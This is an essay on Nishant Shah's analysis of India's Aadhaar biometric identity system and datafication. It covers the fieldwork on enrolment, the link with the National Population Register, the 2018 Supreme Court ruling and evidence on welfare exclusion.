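# Nishant Shah on datafication, digital identity and Aadhaar in India

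## Aadhaar and the first field research, 2009 to 2013

Aadhaar is India's biometric identity system. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), the government agency that runs it, gives each resident who enrols a 12-digit number and stores it with the person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. Officials first called the system the UID, for "unique identity"; the name Aadhaar, which means "foundation", came later. Banks, ration shops and ministries use the number to verify people's identities. Aadhaar is a very large example of datafication, which means turning people's lives and circumstances into data that institutions act on.

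Nishant Shah, a scholar of digital cultures, has studied Aadhaar since 2010. He co-founded the Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation in Bangalore. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Nishant Shah* page lists his later posts in Germany and the Netherlands. He is now Professor of Global Media and Culture at that university and director of its Digital Narratives Studio, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nishant Shah* page at Harvard. His central claim about Aadhaar, made in a 2015 essay, is that it confuses who a person is with how a database picks that person out. By then he had spent several years on a field study of the system.

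### How the system works

The government created the UIDAI on 28 January 2009, as the economist Reetika Khera notes in *Aadhaar* (2019). The agency signed agreements with "registrars", such as state food departments and the State Bank of India, to enrol people on its behalf. *Notes from the field in Jharkhand and Andhra Pradesh* (2011), by the lawyer Sruti Chaganti, reports that registrars in those two states hired private firms to carry out the enrolment. At an enrolment station, an operator recorded the resident's name, address, gender and age, photographed their face, and scanned all ten fingers and both irises. A resident without documents could rely on an "introducer", someone the registrar had authorised to vouch for people.

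The UIDAI then checked for duplicates by comparing the new record with every record already in its central database. Sarkar (2013), in *The Unique Identity project and the New 'Bureaucratic Moment' in India*, describes this as 1:n matching. If nothing matched, the UIDAI treated the person as new, generated a random number and sent it by post.

Authentication is a much smaller job. A shop or bank submits the person's number with a biometric such as a fingerprint, and the UIDAI compares it only with the record stored under that number. Sarkar likens this to opening a single marked drawer. The UIDAI answers yes or no, but Belorgey and Jaffrelot (2021) point out in *Identifying 1.3 Billion Indians Biometrically* that on request it can also release everything on file except the biometrics, including the person's name and address.

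Enrolment in Aadhaar does not itself entitle anyone to anything, unlike a driving licence, which permits its holder to drive. In Chaganti's account, enrolment only ties a body to a number, and the number becomes valuable through repeated use. For that, other institutions have to add it to their own records, a step officials call seeding. Once a ration list, a pension roll and a bank account all carry the same number, anyone with access to them can match the entries.

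Aadhaar has about 1.34 billion live holders and has handled more than 170 billion authentications since it began, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system* (2026), a statement to parliament of 18 March. Digital India's *UIDAI records 231 crore Aadhaar authentication transactions in November* reports 2.31 billion authentications in November 2025 alone. More than 3,100 schemes that pay benefits directly to recipients now use the system, according to the ministry's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026).

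Those 1.34 billion holders need not be citizens. Under the Aadhaar Act of 2016, anyone who has lived in India for at least 182 of the previous 365 days may apply. From 2003 the government ran a pilot for a national identity card. Sarkar reports that officials found it "a complicated and involved issue" to decide who was a citizen, so they chose to register all usual residents instead. The UID's planners had meanwhile intended to start from the electoral roll, which lists citizens, but switched to fresh enrolment. Enrolling residents also suited the UIDAI's announced purpose, since the people who most lacked papers were the least able to prove citizenship.

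### The case for a number, and the case against needing one

Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, became the UIDAI's first chairman in 2009. In his 2008 book *Imagining India*, he estimated the "leakages" from India's subsidy schemes at 50 per cent or more. Montek Singh Ahluwalia, who ran the Planning Commission, estimated in 2008 that only 16 per cent of the money for subsidised food reached its intended recipients. On this view, part of the loss came from invented or duplicate names on the lists of beneficiaries, whose rations somebody else collected. If every name had to match one living person, the false names would drop out, and the state could then pay cash straight into bank accounts and do without many of the intermediaries.

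The other half of the case concerned people who could not prove who they were. A migrant worker with no birth certificate or fixed address depends on somebody's endorsement to open an account or claim a ration. Fingerprints need no endorsement and go wherever the worker goes. In Inclusion, Nilekani spoke of growth along "a path where people are not left behind". The UIDAI also asked few questions, and the 2016 Act forbids it to record caste, religion, income or medical history. This appealed to people whose caste or family name had always counted against them.

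One case in an essay in the magazine Limn suggests that the leakage argument may not have required a biometric database. The writer knew the manager of a small cooking-gas agency near Delhi, where the customer list shrank by more than half when every customer had to show proof of identity and residence. Duplicates were plainly a problem there, but customers could show an Aadhaar number or any other legitimate document, so ordinary papers were enough to expose the false entries.

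Jean Drèze, a development economist who has worked for decades on hunger and rural employment, instead attacked the UIDAI's claim that enrolment was voluntary. In 2010 the Planning Commission proposed that the planned food security law should make UID numbers mandatory, which Drèze summed up as "No UID, no food". The UIDAI's claim and the commission's proposal were formally compatible, because the UIDAI issued the number but did not demand it. That distinction made no difference to a family living on subsidised grain. In *The Hindu* that November, Drèze compared the claim that enrolment was voluntary to poisoning a village well, selling bottled water, and claiming that people bought the water voluntarily.

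Two years later, in the same newspaper, Bharat Bhatti, Drèze and Khera wrote about the rural employment scheme, which guarantees rural households 100 days of paid work a year. They foresaw a "potent recipe for chaos" if workers lost their bank passbooks and had to collect wages through a system that needed the internet in places that had none. This objection is about execution, and better equipment could in principle meet it. Drèze's argument about the well is harder to meet, since it holds even if every scanner works perfectly. In its March 2026 statement, the ministry still listed connectivity among the causes of failed authentication, along with mismatched biometrics, and cited the rule in the 2016 Act that no eligible person may lose a benefit because authentication fails.

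### The Identity Project

The team that Shah joined in 2010 started out more hopeful than Drèze. Shah, the film scholar Ashish Rajadhyaksha, the researcher Nafis Hasan, Chaganti and others set up The Identity Project at the Centre for the Study of Culture and Society in Bangalore. As Shah, Rajadhyaksha and Hasan recount in *Overload, Creep, Excess* (2022), the project ran for three years, with four workshops, three books and fieldwork in seven states. Friends and colleagues warned the team of totalitarian designs, but it decided to withhold judgment and watch.

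Rajadhyaksha gives the reasons in his chapter of the book. The UIDAI was offering a "dumb" number, one that was random and contained no information, to anyone who lived in the country. It seemed that such a number might flatten some of the hierarchies that status, family and education had built into older proofs of identity. It might also help with what planners called the last mile, the final stage of getting a government payment to the person it was meant for, where so much money disappeared. The team wanted to study the consequences as they happened.

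The researchers filmed much of what they saw. The project's video archive, Pad.ma, holds long and mostly unstructured, by design, conversations with people enrolling, village officials, state bureaucrats and the staff of private enrolment firms. This footage is good evidence that something happened at a given centre, but poor evidence of how often it happened across a country of more than a billion people.

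Chaganti's notes of April 2011 contain the observation most relevant to Drèze's worry. Registrars could add their own questions to the UIDAI's short list, and in Andhra Pradesh they asked about caste, pension and job-card numbers, bank account and cooking-gas connection. Some answers were compulsory and others optional, but residents at the centres Chaganti visited did not seem to distinguish between them, and nobody advised them properly. Bank details were voluntary on the UIDAI's own form, while the state's form had a space for the account number and did not indicate that it could be left blank. Shah and colleagues repeat the passage nearly word for word in 2022, so the two texts amount to one observation, made at a few centres and without a count.

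The payment terms help to explain why staff might not tell residents which questions they could skip. The UIDAI paid registrars 50 rupees for each of the first 100 million enrolments, and firms bid for the work at a price per head, as low as 23 rupees in Hyderabad district. Staff there tried to enrol each person in four to six minutes, and explaining the optional questions would have added time and cost. The Ministry of Petroleum also paid the Andhra Pradesh registrar 40 rupees for each family whose cooking-gas details it collected, so the registrar had a reason to want the extra answers.

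Not every centre worked like this. In one of the project's own clips, a woman on the staff takes a resident through the form, and the clip's summary lists email and phone number as optional. She adds that many people were exercising their right not to link their Aadhaar number to their bank and tax details. This is one staff member's account, not a count, but it suggests that people could and did refuse when told they had the choice. Where nobody told them, people gave up information because they did not know they could refuse. This differs from the problem Drèze had described, in which people knew they could refuse but could not risk doing so.

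Chaganti also often saw the scanners fail. Age, abrasions, dirt and oil spoiled fingerprints, and some residents in Jharkhand could not comfortably hold their eyes at the angle the iris scanner needed. After four failed attempts, an operator could override the software and save a print with as little as 20 to 30 per cent of the required clarity. The woman in the clip gave a minimum of 60 per cent, so practice may have varied. When an operator saves a weak print, the UIDAI compares the same finger with it at every later authentication.

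The UIDAI, the registrar and the enrolment firm each held a copy of the enrolment data. The registrar's copy included biometrics, and the firm's appeared to remain unencrypted on the machine where the operator had entered it. Andhra Pradesh used barcodes to sort its copy into families, because its welfare schemes dealt with households. The UIDAI could therefore say truthfully that it held very little about anyone, while a state department held much more under the same number. Rajadhyaksha calls these two collections little Aadhaar and Big Aadhaar.

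He calls the movement from one to the other function creep, the spread of a system to purposes beyond its original one. The legal researcher Usha Ramanathan (2015) similarly complains that promoters first presented the project simply as a way to give the poor and undocumented an identity, but that five years later it threatened access to many kinds of services. The term fits what residents experienced, but it may somewhat understate how much of this spread officials planned. By April 2011, when most Indians had yet to enrol, the UIDAI was already offering each state up to 100 million rupees to connect its databases and add Aadhaar numbers to them.

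### The National Population Register

Aadhaar's most consequential link was with a rival, the Home Ministry's National Population Register. The register originated in border security after the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan, when officials wanted a way to tell Indian citizens in Kashmir from infiltrators. A 2003 amendment to the citizenship law allowed the government to register every citizen compulsorily and issue identity cards. The register that followed covered "usual residents", people who had lived in a place for six months or intended to, and they could not decline.

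The register was far more intrusive than Aadhaar. It covered 15 items of data, including marital status, education and occupation, and the head of each family was legally liable for its members. Aadhaar allowed introducers to vouch for people with no papers, whereas the register's planners proposed a "social audit", in which officials would post each person's details, photograph and Aadhaar number in the neighbourhood and invite objections. P. Chidambaram, the home minister who championed the register, was also planning an intelligence grid to connect 21 sets of databases, including bank, tax and travel records.

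When the Home Ministry announced that it too would collect biometrics, the two bodies were duplicating each other's work. In January 2012 the government tried to settle the dispute by dividing the country between them. That failed. Under the compromise that followed, the register's data would go to the UIDAI to be checked for duplicates, and the register's version would prevail wherever the two sets of data differed. A 2010 decision had already added the Aadhaar number to the register, and any future national identity card was to carry it. The connection was visible in enrolment by April 2011, when Chaganti found a space on the Aadhaar form for the resident's population register receipt number.

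At the time, the Identity Project's researchers saw this as a conflict between opposing systems. Looking back, Shah and colleagues conclude that the two systems "were indeed always meant to be two halves of a single picture". Krishnaswamy (2013), a contributor to the project's 2013 book, had already come close to this view in *The Unique Identification Number and the National Population Register*, arguing that constitutional lawyers had to consider the two together, whatever their supposed differences. Sarkar's history gives the later reading some support, since a group of ministers had the task of bringing the two schemes together before the UIDAI existed.

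But "always meant" is too strong. Nilekani's team fought hard to keep Home Ministry officials from gaining control of the UIDAI, and a government with a single settled design would hardly have needed to split the map. The record suggests that a shared database was planned early, but that control of it was contested. For people enrolling, the sharing mattered more than who controlled the database. Someone who gave fingerprints to draw rations now had a number that also belonged in a register based on citizenship law.

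The UIDAI's engineers publicly told critics that the various databases would stay separate, but according to the essay in Limn, some of them privately conceded that politicians could use Aadhaar to merge them. When the writer raised this with one of the most senior engineers, the engineer was upset. He said they had built an identity free of corruption, and there was a limit to what engineers could do if politicians misused it.

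## Shah's 2015 argument that identification is replacing identity

In *Identity and Identification: The Individual in the Time of Networked Governance*, published in the Socio-Legal Review in 2015, Shah argues that Aadhaar's designers built a means of identification and presented it as an identity. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud quoted the essay at length in his dissent from the Supreme Court of India's 2018 ruling on Aadhaar.

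The core of the essay runs roughly like this:

1. Aadhaar's official documents use "identity" and "identification" interchangeably.
2. The two are different. Identity is who a person is, including what they choose to claim, change or reject, and it once included a right not to be identified. Identification is the procedure by which a system singles a person out through identifiers, such as a number or a fingerprint.
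3. Aadhaar works only with identifiers.
4. So, as governments come to run on databases like Aadhaar's, identification becomes the only form of identity that counts.

Official documents support Shah's claim about wording. The agency is called the Unique Identification Authority, but its 2009 working paper was titled *Creating a Unique Identity for Every Resident in India*. Rajadhyaksha, Shah's colleague on the Identity Project, recalls in *Ambivalences of 'Creep'* (The India Forum, 2020) that the planners insisted they were not issuing an identity card, only a means of identifying people who were due benefits. Both terms were still in use after Shah's essay. The official statement of reasons for the 2016 Aadhaar Act describes the "correct identification" of beneficiaries as a challenge, and in the next sentence attributes the problem to the "failure to establish identity".

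Shah denies that this loose wording is a mere "semantic slip of the keyboard". The wording proves little by itself, since most people would call a driving licence proof of identity without confusing the licence with the driver. Shah's reason is that Aadhaar offered banks a way to check customers and also offered people with no papers a first official document, which would help them get through government databases that were "disconnected and often hostile". Such a person has no other official identity to set against the one in the database.

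### Was there a right not to be identified?

An interview by the research firm Caribou, from an Identities Project unconnected with Shah's, illustrates what Shah thinks a database leaves out. Caribou spoke to someone born and raised as Devi. When a school refused to admit the child, the father changed the name to Durgadas to secure a place, and did not foresee the trouble that two names would cause later. Both names are part of this person's life, but a record with one name field can hold only one of them.

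Other people want to leave an identity behind. Bezwada Wilson, who campaigns for Dalit workers forced by their caste to clean latrines by hand, objected in 2017 that people who escaped this work would still have their former occupation and origins on file. Aadhaar itself does not record occupation, but databases that carry the Aadhaar number can.

However, Durgadas's trouble began with a school's paperwork, and the state insisted on one identity per body long before Aadhaar. In late colonial Bengal, a wandering ascetic claimed to be a landowner whose family had cremated him years before. Officials tried to prove him an impostor but failed, in a dispute that reached the Privy Council in London. He could at least give his own account in court, and most of the family supported him.

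So Shah's "once" probably makes the past sound better than it was. In his dissent, Chandrachud borrows the phrase "privacy by obscurity" for the privacy people had by accident because paper records were so inefficient. The phrase seems to describe what Aadhaar took away better than the word "right" does. A person could be one thing to the school and another to the ration office because no clerk could easily compare the files. This weakens Shah's history but not his conclusion, since seeding ends that accidental privacy.

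### What Aadhaar checks

Shah argues less convincingly that Aadhaar works only with identifiers. He writes that a person enrolling "needs no proof to substantiate or validate the information provided". He concludes that names and addresses are "empty signifiers", and that anybody can assume any identity as long as they supply the biometrics.

Shah's description fits Aadhaar's check for duplicates, which someone with a false name will pass so long as their fingerprints and irises are new to the database. It does not fit the rules for verifying a new entry. In December 2009 a UIDAI committee accepted three ways of doing this: supporting documents, an approved introducer, or the public scrutiny that the National Population Register used. The 2016 regulations list 18 documents that count as proof of identity and 33 that count as proof of address.

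Shah (2017) makes a better case for the same conclusion in a newspaper column from the spring when the government tied Aadhaar to taxes. He compares Aadhaar with Facebook, which offered to display people's friendships and ended up changing what they meant by a friend. He argues that Aadhaar, too, is presented as describing an identity that people already have, but creates a new system in which they must find a place, with penalties for opting out. On this version of the argument, it hardly matters how carefully the enrolment staff check papers, because if the ration shop, the bank and the tax office all act on the record, the record determines what a person can do, whether or not it is accurate.

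### The data subject and the quantified self

Shah uses the sociologist Manuel Castells's idea of a network society, which organises its main activities around electronic information networks. Shah sees a person in such a society as both a data subject and a quantified self.

In data protection law, a data subject is the person whom the data describe. Shah uses the term differently, to mean a person extended through digital relations and "no longer confined to the biological discreteness" of a body. Through ideas and exchanges online, this person is present in places where the body is not, and the line between public and private blurs. According to the dissent in the Supreme Court of India case, Shah notes that the term is ambivalent. It could mean the individual whose identity validates the data or the identity that the data sets construct.

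The quantified self is the person assembled from recorded actions, such as purchases, bank transfers and visits to a ration shop. Shah calls this self "atomic". Institutions can mine it for anything from a genetic blueprint to a social profile.

Rajadhyaksha treats the data subject as the citizen, who can choose how to present an identity or repudiate it, and the quantified self as a unit in a population, whom the state counts, ranks and delivers things to. He takes this from an older distinction in political theory between citizens, who hold rights, and populations, which governments manage. The data subject therefore corresponds closely to identity, and the quantified self to identification. The same distinction between citizens and populations appears throughout his 2020 essay in The India Forum.

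It may be too neat. The passages on the data subject that Rajadhyaksha quotes from Shah are about extended reach and blurred boundaries, not choice. Shah also addressed the point in *The self as a network*, a talk for a conference in Berlin in September 2015. Its abstract, which uses "digital subject" instead of "data subject", describes both figures as "new configurations of the self" that defy the idea of an individual self. It adds that people's demands of database governance "cannot be about restitution of the old self".

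Shah's wording therefore favours the reading on which both figures are new. If the data subject is the familiar citizen, one should ask a government to protect that citizen from the profile. But if the network produces both figures, no untouched self remains to protect, and keeping one's data out of the system would not bring it back. This helps explain why Shah, in the 2017 column, refuses to side with either Aadhaar's supporters or its opponents, and says that the question is not about the right to privacy either.

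### Tommy Singh and the indifferent network

In April 2015 Azam Khan, a supervisor at an enrolment agency in Umri, a town in Madhya Pradesh, got an Aadhaar card for his dog. According to the Deccan Herald, the card gave the name as Tommy Singh, son of Sheru Singh, male, born on 26 November 2009. Quartz's *India has over a billion Aadhaar IDs* reports that the dog's number was also linked to a cooking-gas account. Police arrested Khan at the start of July, at least two months after he got the card, going by the dates in Business Standard's *Man gets Aadhar card for dog, arrested* (2015).

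People online found the story very funny. The obvious response was that the database had failed to match reality and should be fixed. Shah objects that this assumes the network has some built-in relation to the world outside it. In his view, when a record does not match a person, people tend to ask why the person does not fit the model, and seldom why the model failed to describe the person.

He therefore sees Tommy the dog as a stand-in for "data scattered across databases", not as a failed stand-in for a human being. The correlation between those data identifies Tommy as a resident of India. For example, a gas company sees a valid Aadhaar number and opens an account, which becomes one more record of a resident called Tommy Singh that another office could rely on. Shah thinks the data probably reached the National Population Register too. None of these steps requires Tommy to be human, and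 inside the system he is "as much an actor or an individual" as anyone else enrolled.

Shah calls such a system an indifferent network, meaning a data network that processes correlations without regard to the person, or dog, behind them. He contrasts it with the UIDAI's 2009 working paper, which he says promised a caring network that would map individuals in all their difference.

Shah also finds hope in this. He says a network that handles the dog as "just another data set" is closer to the etymological meaning of identity, from the Latin for "the same", than everyday speech is. Presumably his point is that a system which only tests whether two things are the same works without prior judgments about who deserves to count, which are common in Indian society. The Identity Project's researchers had hoped for similar neutrality from the "dumb" number.

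Shah then proposes rethinking the individual as a "networked subject", formed by both older categories of being and computation. (In 2022 he called the person whom networks remake a "youser".) Rajadhyaksha describes the alternatives. One is to keep the private self out of all data-gathering, which is what most people mean by privacy. Another is to fear that the counted self will entirely replace the self that chooses. Shah's proposal is closest to a third view, that the two selves can be kept aligned so that people keep the power to choose once they are counted.

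The number's indifference to details such as caste does not extend to the databases that use it. Chaganti found that Andhra Pradesh's enrolment form asked about caste, and a number that does not encode caste can still link two lists that record it. Keeping the two selves consistent would also require someone to decide which entries people may change and to make every linked office accept the changes.

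### A matching fingerprint and a changed record

Suppose a woman has drawn subsidised grain for years. The state then uses Aadhaar numbers to compare its ration database with the vehicle registry. Her son is on the same ration card, and the registry still lists a car under his number, though he sold it two years ago. The software marks the household ineligible.

In April she puts her finger on the scanner at the ration shop, and the UIDAI returns a yes. The shop's device then looks up her household in the ration database and shows that she is due nothing.

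The fingerprint scan correctly identified the woman at the counter as the person who enrolled under this number. But the ration department had already decided in March that her household did not qualify for grain, based on another office's record and a rule about cars. She cannot contest that decision by scanning her finger again, because the scan only confirms that the ineligible household is hers.

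In a 2017 speech quoted by The India Forum (2026), Nilekani blamed "ghost and duplicate beneficiaries" on the lack of a proper ID system. She is not one of these either, because she exists and appears on the list once.

The example shows that Shah's "identification" covers two operations. Identification in the narrow sense, singling a person out, worked properly here and did her no harm. The entry about the car and the rule that acted on it displaced her own account of her household, and both belong to the quantified self. His thesis is more convincing as a claim about the two operations combined, because a reliable match can attach an unreliable record to someone so firmly that she cannot disown it. With a paper list, she might have argued that the entry referred to another woman of the same name.

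A defender of Aadhaar could fairly answer that clerks wrongly struck people off paper lists too, and that the department was at fault for removing a household without first asking it about the car. But linked databases make it easy not to ask, since the change can go through without any official looking at her case.

### Does the arrest refute Shah?

Police charged Khan with forgery, so the state plainly regarded Tommy's card as an error. It reacted the same way in July 2025, after officials in Bihar issued a residence certificate to "Dog Babu", with a photograph of a stray and parents whose names also meant "dog". The district administration cancelled the certificate "as soon as the matter came to light", according to The Week's *Bihar Residence certificate issued in favour of 'dog babu'* (2025), and lodged a police case. Officials could still tell a dog from a resident, so it is hard to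 see how identification has become the only identity that counts.

The best defence of Shah separates the network's logic from the institution that polices it. Tommy came to light through a complaint from local people, not a database query. They were angry that they were struggling to get cards while the agency, they alleged, issued them to animals, and NDTV reports that one of them went to the police. In Bihar, Onmanorama (2025) reports, the applicant had used the Aadhaar cards of a couple from Delhi, so the identifiers of two real people helped a false application get approved. Some of the indifference was human, though, because an official also approved the application.

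The UIDAI sometimes catches false entries itself. In 2017 the operator of an enrolment centre in Rajasthan tried to register Osama bin Laden, with an address in "Abbottabad". The Quint's *Man Tries to Enrol Aadhaar in Osama Bin Laden's Name, Arrested* (2017) says that the UIDAI noticed and filed a complaint. The application had no thumbprint or iris scan. If that gap gave it away, the case rather supports Shah, because the system detected a missing identifier, but if an employee recognised the name, the institution caught the false entry rather than the system.

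Tommy is an awkward example for Shah in one respect, because Shah says that biometrics are the one thing a person must provide to enrol, and a dog has no human fingerprints. Khan must have skipped or got round that step, much as the operators Chaganti watched could override the software when a scan failed. The card is therefore better evidence of what a dishonest supervisor could do than of how the matching software would handle a dog.

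Fingerprint authentication does not quite fit Rajadhyaksha's explanation of Shah, in which the data has no exterior and exists only inside a network that refers to itself. Authentication fails unless a living person presents a finger. But the finger counts only for its likeness to a stored scan. If years of manual work have worn it smooth, the device reports a failed match, and the worker has to try again or prove who she is another way. Here the person does fall short of the model, as Shah says. The fingerprint is the network's only contact with the outside world during the check, and it carries no information about the son's car.

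Separating the network from the institution saves Shah's argument but weakens it. A filing cabinet is also indifferent to the people in its files, so indifference can't be what is new. The word "only" also has to go, since neighbours and police officers could still overrule the record. The remaining claim is that identification displaces identity when an institution acts on the record and nobody who knows better has the power to correct it. Tommy's case was easy to put right because anyone could see that he was a dog, but nobody at the ration shop can see that the woman's son has sold his car.

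## The 2018 Supreme Court case and the evidence on exclusion

In 2012 K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, asked the Supreme Court of India to stop Aadhaar, and other petitioners brought similar cases. In August 2017 nine judges ruled that the constitution protects privacy as a fundamental right. Five judges then considered whether Aadhaar violated that right, and on 26 September 2018 they upheld most of the system by four votes to one. *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) and another versus Union of India and others*, a summary by the People's Archive of Rural India (PARI), explains how the bench divided. Justice A.K. Sikri wrote the majority judgment for himself and two colleagues, Justice Ashok Bhushan supported it in a separate opinion, and Justice Chandrachud dissented.

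### What the majority allowed

Under the 2017 ruling, the government may restrict privacy only through a law, for a legitimate purpose, and in proportion to that purpose. The 2016 Act was the law and getting welfare to the right people was the purpose, so the hardest question was whether the restriction was proportionate. The Supreme Court of India's *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018) divides that question into four tests. The measure must have a legitimate goal and be a suitable way of reaching it. There must be no equally effective alternative that restricts the right less, and the harm to the person must not outweigh the gain. Sikri found that Aadhaar passed all four.

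On the last test, Sikri weighed a poor woman's control over her personal information against her need for enough to eat, treating both as part of her dignity. He thought she gave up very little control, since the UIDAI collects few details and does not learn where or why she authenticates. In return she gained access to welfare and what he called a "unique identity". He conceded that enrolment "virtually becomes compulsory" for anyone who needs benefits. Drèze had complained of this in 2010, but Sikri held that the compulsion was justified.

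Sikri (2018) opens the judgment with an epigraph about uniqueness and says Aadhaar's central message is that "unique makes you the only one". This illustrates Shah's thesis very well, because the check for duplicates shows only that a record is unique, while Sikri presents uniqueness as something the system gives the person.

The majority did set limits on where the government and companies could demand the number:

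| Use or rule | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar for subsidies and welfare benefits | Upheld | Legitimate aim, small intrusion |
| Linking Aadhaar to income tax | Upheld | Backed by a law and proportionate |
| Use by private companies under a contract | Struck down | A contract is not a law, and companies could exploit the data |
| Compulsory linking to bank accounts | Struck down | Disproportionate, since people who did not comply would lose the use of their accounts |
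| Compulsory linking to mobile numbers | Struck down | No law behind it |
| Keeping authentication records for five years | Struck down | Six months is the most the Court would permit |
| Aadhaar as a condition of school admission | Not permitted | Schooling is a right for children aged 6 to 14, not a benefit |

The majority's answer on exclusion is much weaker. The UIDAI claimed that its biometrics were 99.76 per cent accurate, and Sikri inferred that 99.76 per cent of beneficiaries would suffer if the project ended. But people whose fingerprints match can still go without grain because the shop is empty or an official has cancelled their ration card. Ending Aadhaar would also cut everyone off only if the state had no other way to recognise them, and it had recognised most of them for decades before Aadhaar.

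Even the accuracy figure was hard to check. In The India Forum's *Datafication and the Erosion of Citizenship Rights* (2026), Rajendran Narayanan, who teaches at Azim Premji University, and Padmini Ramesh, a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins, cite a 2021 report by India's national auditor, which found that the UIDAI had no system for analysing why authentications failed. The auditor also doubted the quality of the original enrolments, because nearly three in four biometric updates came from residents who paid to replace faulty biometrics.

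Sikri called the exclusion of some people an "unproven plea", though he did not deny that failed scans could deprive people of benefits. He said the remedy was to fix the failures, and recorded the attorney general's assurance that no deserving person would be denied benefits because of a failed scan. The ruling therefore depended heavily on how officials would behave at the ration shop.

### What Chandrachud took from Shah

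Chandrachud would have struck down the whole Act on a procedural ground. The government had passed it as a money bill, a type of law that the upper house of parliament cannot block, and he held that it did not qualify as one. He then considered the merits, so his argument about identity was an additional reason to strike down the Act.

The "Identity and Identification" section of Chandrachud's dissent begins with a distinction close to Shah's. He describes identity as what "we would wish the world to know us as", and identification as "a matter of proof". He accepts the need for proof, pointing out that people need a passport to travel and a licence to drive, and that international law obliges states to recognise everyone as a person before the law. He then quotes Shah's essay.

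The quotation includes Shah's claim that enrolment requires no proof. Two paragraphs later, Chandrachud lists the documents that the regulations accept as proof, without mentioning the conflict. He seems to have quoted Shah for the larger point without checking this detail.

Paragraph 185 is the closest to Shah. It contains his claim that identification has become the only form of identity, followed by the claim that requiring one mode of proof violates free choice. At that point, however, Chandrachud is reporting the petitioners' submission. This part of the judgment ends in the government's favour, with a finding that the state has a legitimate interest in ensuring that welfare money reaches the right people.

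Chandrachud gives his own version some ninety pages later. On pensions, he writes that the state cannot deny a right by insisting on "one and only one means of identification". He then borrows from the economist Amartya Sen, who argues that everybody has many identities and some freedom to decide which matter most. Chandrachud says the constitution protects this variety, and the state may not make anyone give up one of their identities. He writes that Aadhaar "can reduce" them all to a 12-digit number. In the formal conclusions at the end of the dissent, he drops the "can" and writes that the technology "reduces" them.

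Chandrachud's dissent turns Shah's description into a legal right, but the two don't fully match. Chandrachud assumes that individuals already have a set of identities, which the constitution must protect from the database. Shah had said that people's demands could not be about restoring an old self, and he found some hope in the network's indifference. On this evidence, Rajadhyaksha is right to think that Chandrachud reads Shah more darkly than Shah may have intended.

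Chandrachud's right is also narrower than the reasoning behind it. It protects a choice among identifiers, whereas Shah's complaint was that identifiers had taken over. Letting people choose how to prove who they are would help a pensioner with worn fingerprints, who could show a bank passbook instead. It would not help the woman whose household lost its grain over a car that her son had sold, because any proof of identity would lead the shopkeeper to the same cancelled entry.

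The state often insists on a single document, as Chandrachud's own example of the passport shows, and one could object to his argument on that ground. His best reply is Aadhaar's scale. A passport is needed for one activity, but by 2018 the government had issued notices requiring Aadhaar for 252 schemes, including school meals, tuberculosis care and help for people freed from bonded labour.

### The manual scavenger and the separate databases

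The dissent's best example concerns manual scavenging, the caste-bound latrine cleaning that Wilson campaigns against. If the state rescues a woman from this work and offers her a place in a rehabilitation scheme, she must give the scheme her Aadhaar number to accept. Aadhaar itself may not record her caste, but the scheme's database now lists her as a manual scavenger under a number that she also gives to her bank, her children's school and the clinic. Chandrachud writes that the stigma "gets permanently fixed to her/his identity". Wilson had raised the same fear a year earlier.

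Any rehabilitation scheme has to keep a list of the people it helps, with or without Aadhaar. The Aadhaar number gives other offices a reliable way to find a particular person on that list. The extent of the harm depends on who can compare the databases, and on this point the majority and the dissent were largely answering different questions.

Relying heavily on a slide presentation by the UIDAI's chief executive, Sikri concluded that it would be very difficult to build a profile of someone from the agency's central database alone. He also noted that the law forbids merging the separate stores of data. Chandrachud concluded that someone could reconstruct a person's life from all the other databases that hold the Aadhaar number. Both conclusions may be correct, since they concern different databases. Chandrachud's matters more to the woman in the example, because the entry she fears was never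 in the UIDAI's database.

To support this argument, Chandrachud cited another piece by Shah, a June 2018 newspaper column, for the idea that linking databases creates a "causal link" between previously unconnected facts that seemed trivial.

According to Sikri's summary, the petitioners argued that once every basic service depended on Aadhaar, the state could cause a person's "civil death" by switching off their number. In older law, civil death meant that a living person lost all legal rights. The 2022 book by Shah, Rajadhyaksha and Hasan credits the phrase to the Court, but it came from the petitioners, who lost. Chandrachud came close to it when he wrote that a resident without an Aadhaar number would be "non-existent in the eyes of the State".

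### How the limits have held

Parliament amended the law within a year. The 2019 act removed the section on private use that the Court had partly struck down, but allowed banks and phone companies to accept Aadhaar from customers who volunteered it. It also let individuals file criminal complaints about misuse, as the majority had recommended. In January 2025 the government issued rules under which private organisations can apply to use Aadhaar authentication for purposes in the public interest, if a ministry supports the request. The majority had objected to private use that rested only on a contract, and these changes give such use a legal basis. It is unclear whether customers really volunteer, since few residents at Chaganti's enrolment centres seemed to know which questions they could skip.

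The weakening of the court's limits on Aadhaar is clearer in schools. The majority held that the Central Board of Secondary Education, which runs national school exams, could not require Aadhaar. The government describes a different number, the student identifier APAAR, as optional, but Narayanan and Ramesh report that the board recently made it compulsory for its exams in classes 10 and 12. A student can get an APAAR number only if their details match across the school register, a national schools database and Aadhaar. A misspelt name or an improvised date of birth, both common in rural India, can therefore keep a student from registering for an exam.

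Aadhaar has also become part of disputes about citizenship, though the UIDAI's founders tried to avoid them by enrolling all residents. In September 2025, during a revision of the electoral roll in Bihar, the Supreme Court told the Election Commission to accept Aadhaar as proof of identity, but not of citizenship. According to the India Forum article, the wider revision of the rolls extends the methods of digital welfare, since people must again prove that they belong on a list.

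### Two trials of biometric welfare

The best evidence on how biometric checks affect welfare comes from two large randomised trials run by the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar. The results of the first trial favoured biometric checks.

The experiment took place in Andhra Pradesh, where the state used its own biometric "Smartcards", not Aadhaar, to pay pensions and wages from the rural employment scheme. The cards reached 157 sub-districts, with about 19 million people, in random order, so the researchers could compare places that had them with places still waiting. IPA's *The Impact of Smartcard Electronic Transfers on Public Distribution* gives the sample as 8,000 households in eight districts. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) report in *Building State Capacity* that leakage fell significantly in both programmes. The time workers saved in collecting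 wages was worth as much as the whole system cost, and recipients overwhelmingly preferred the new system. Access to payments did not fall.

This was the opposite of the chaos that Bhatti, Drèze and Khera had predicted for biometric wage payments, probably in part because Andhra Pradesh kept paying people who had no card or whose fingerprint checks failed.

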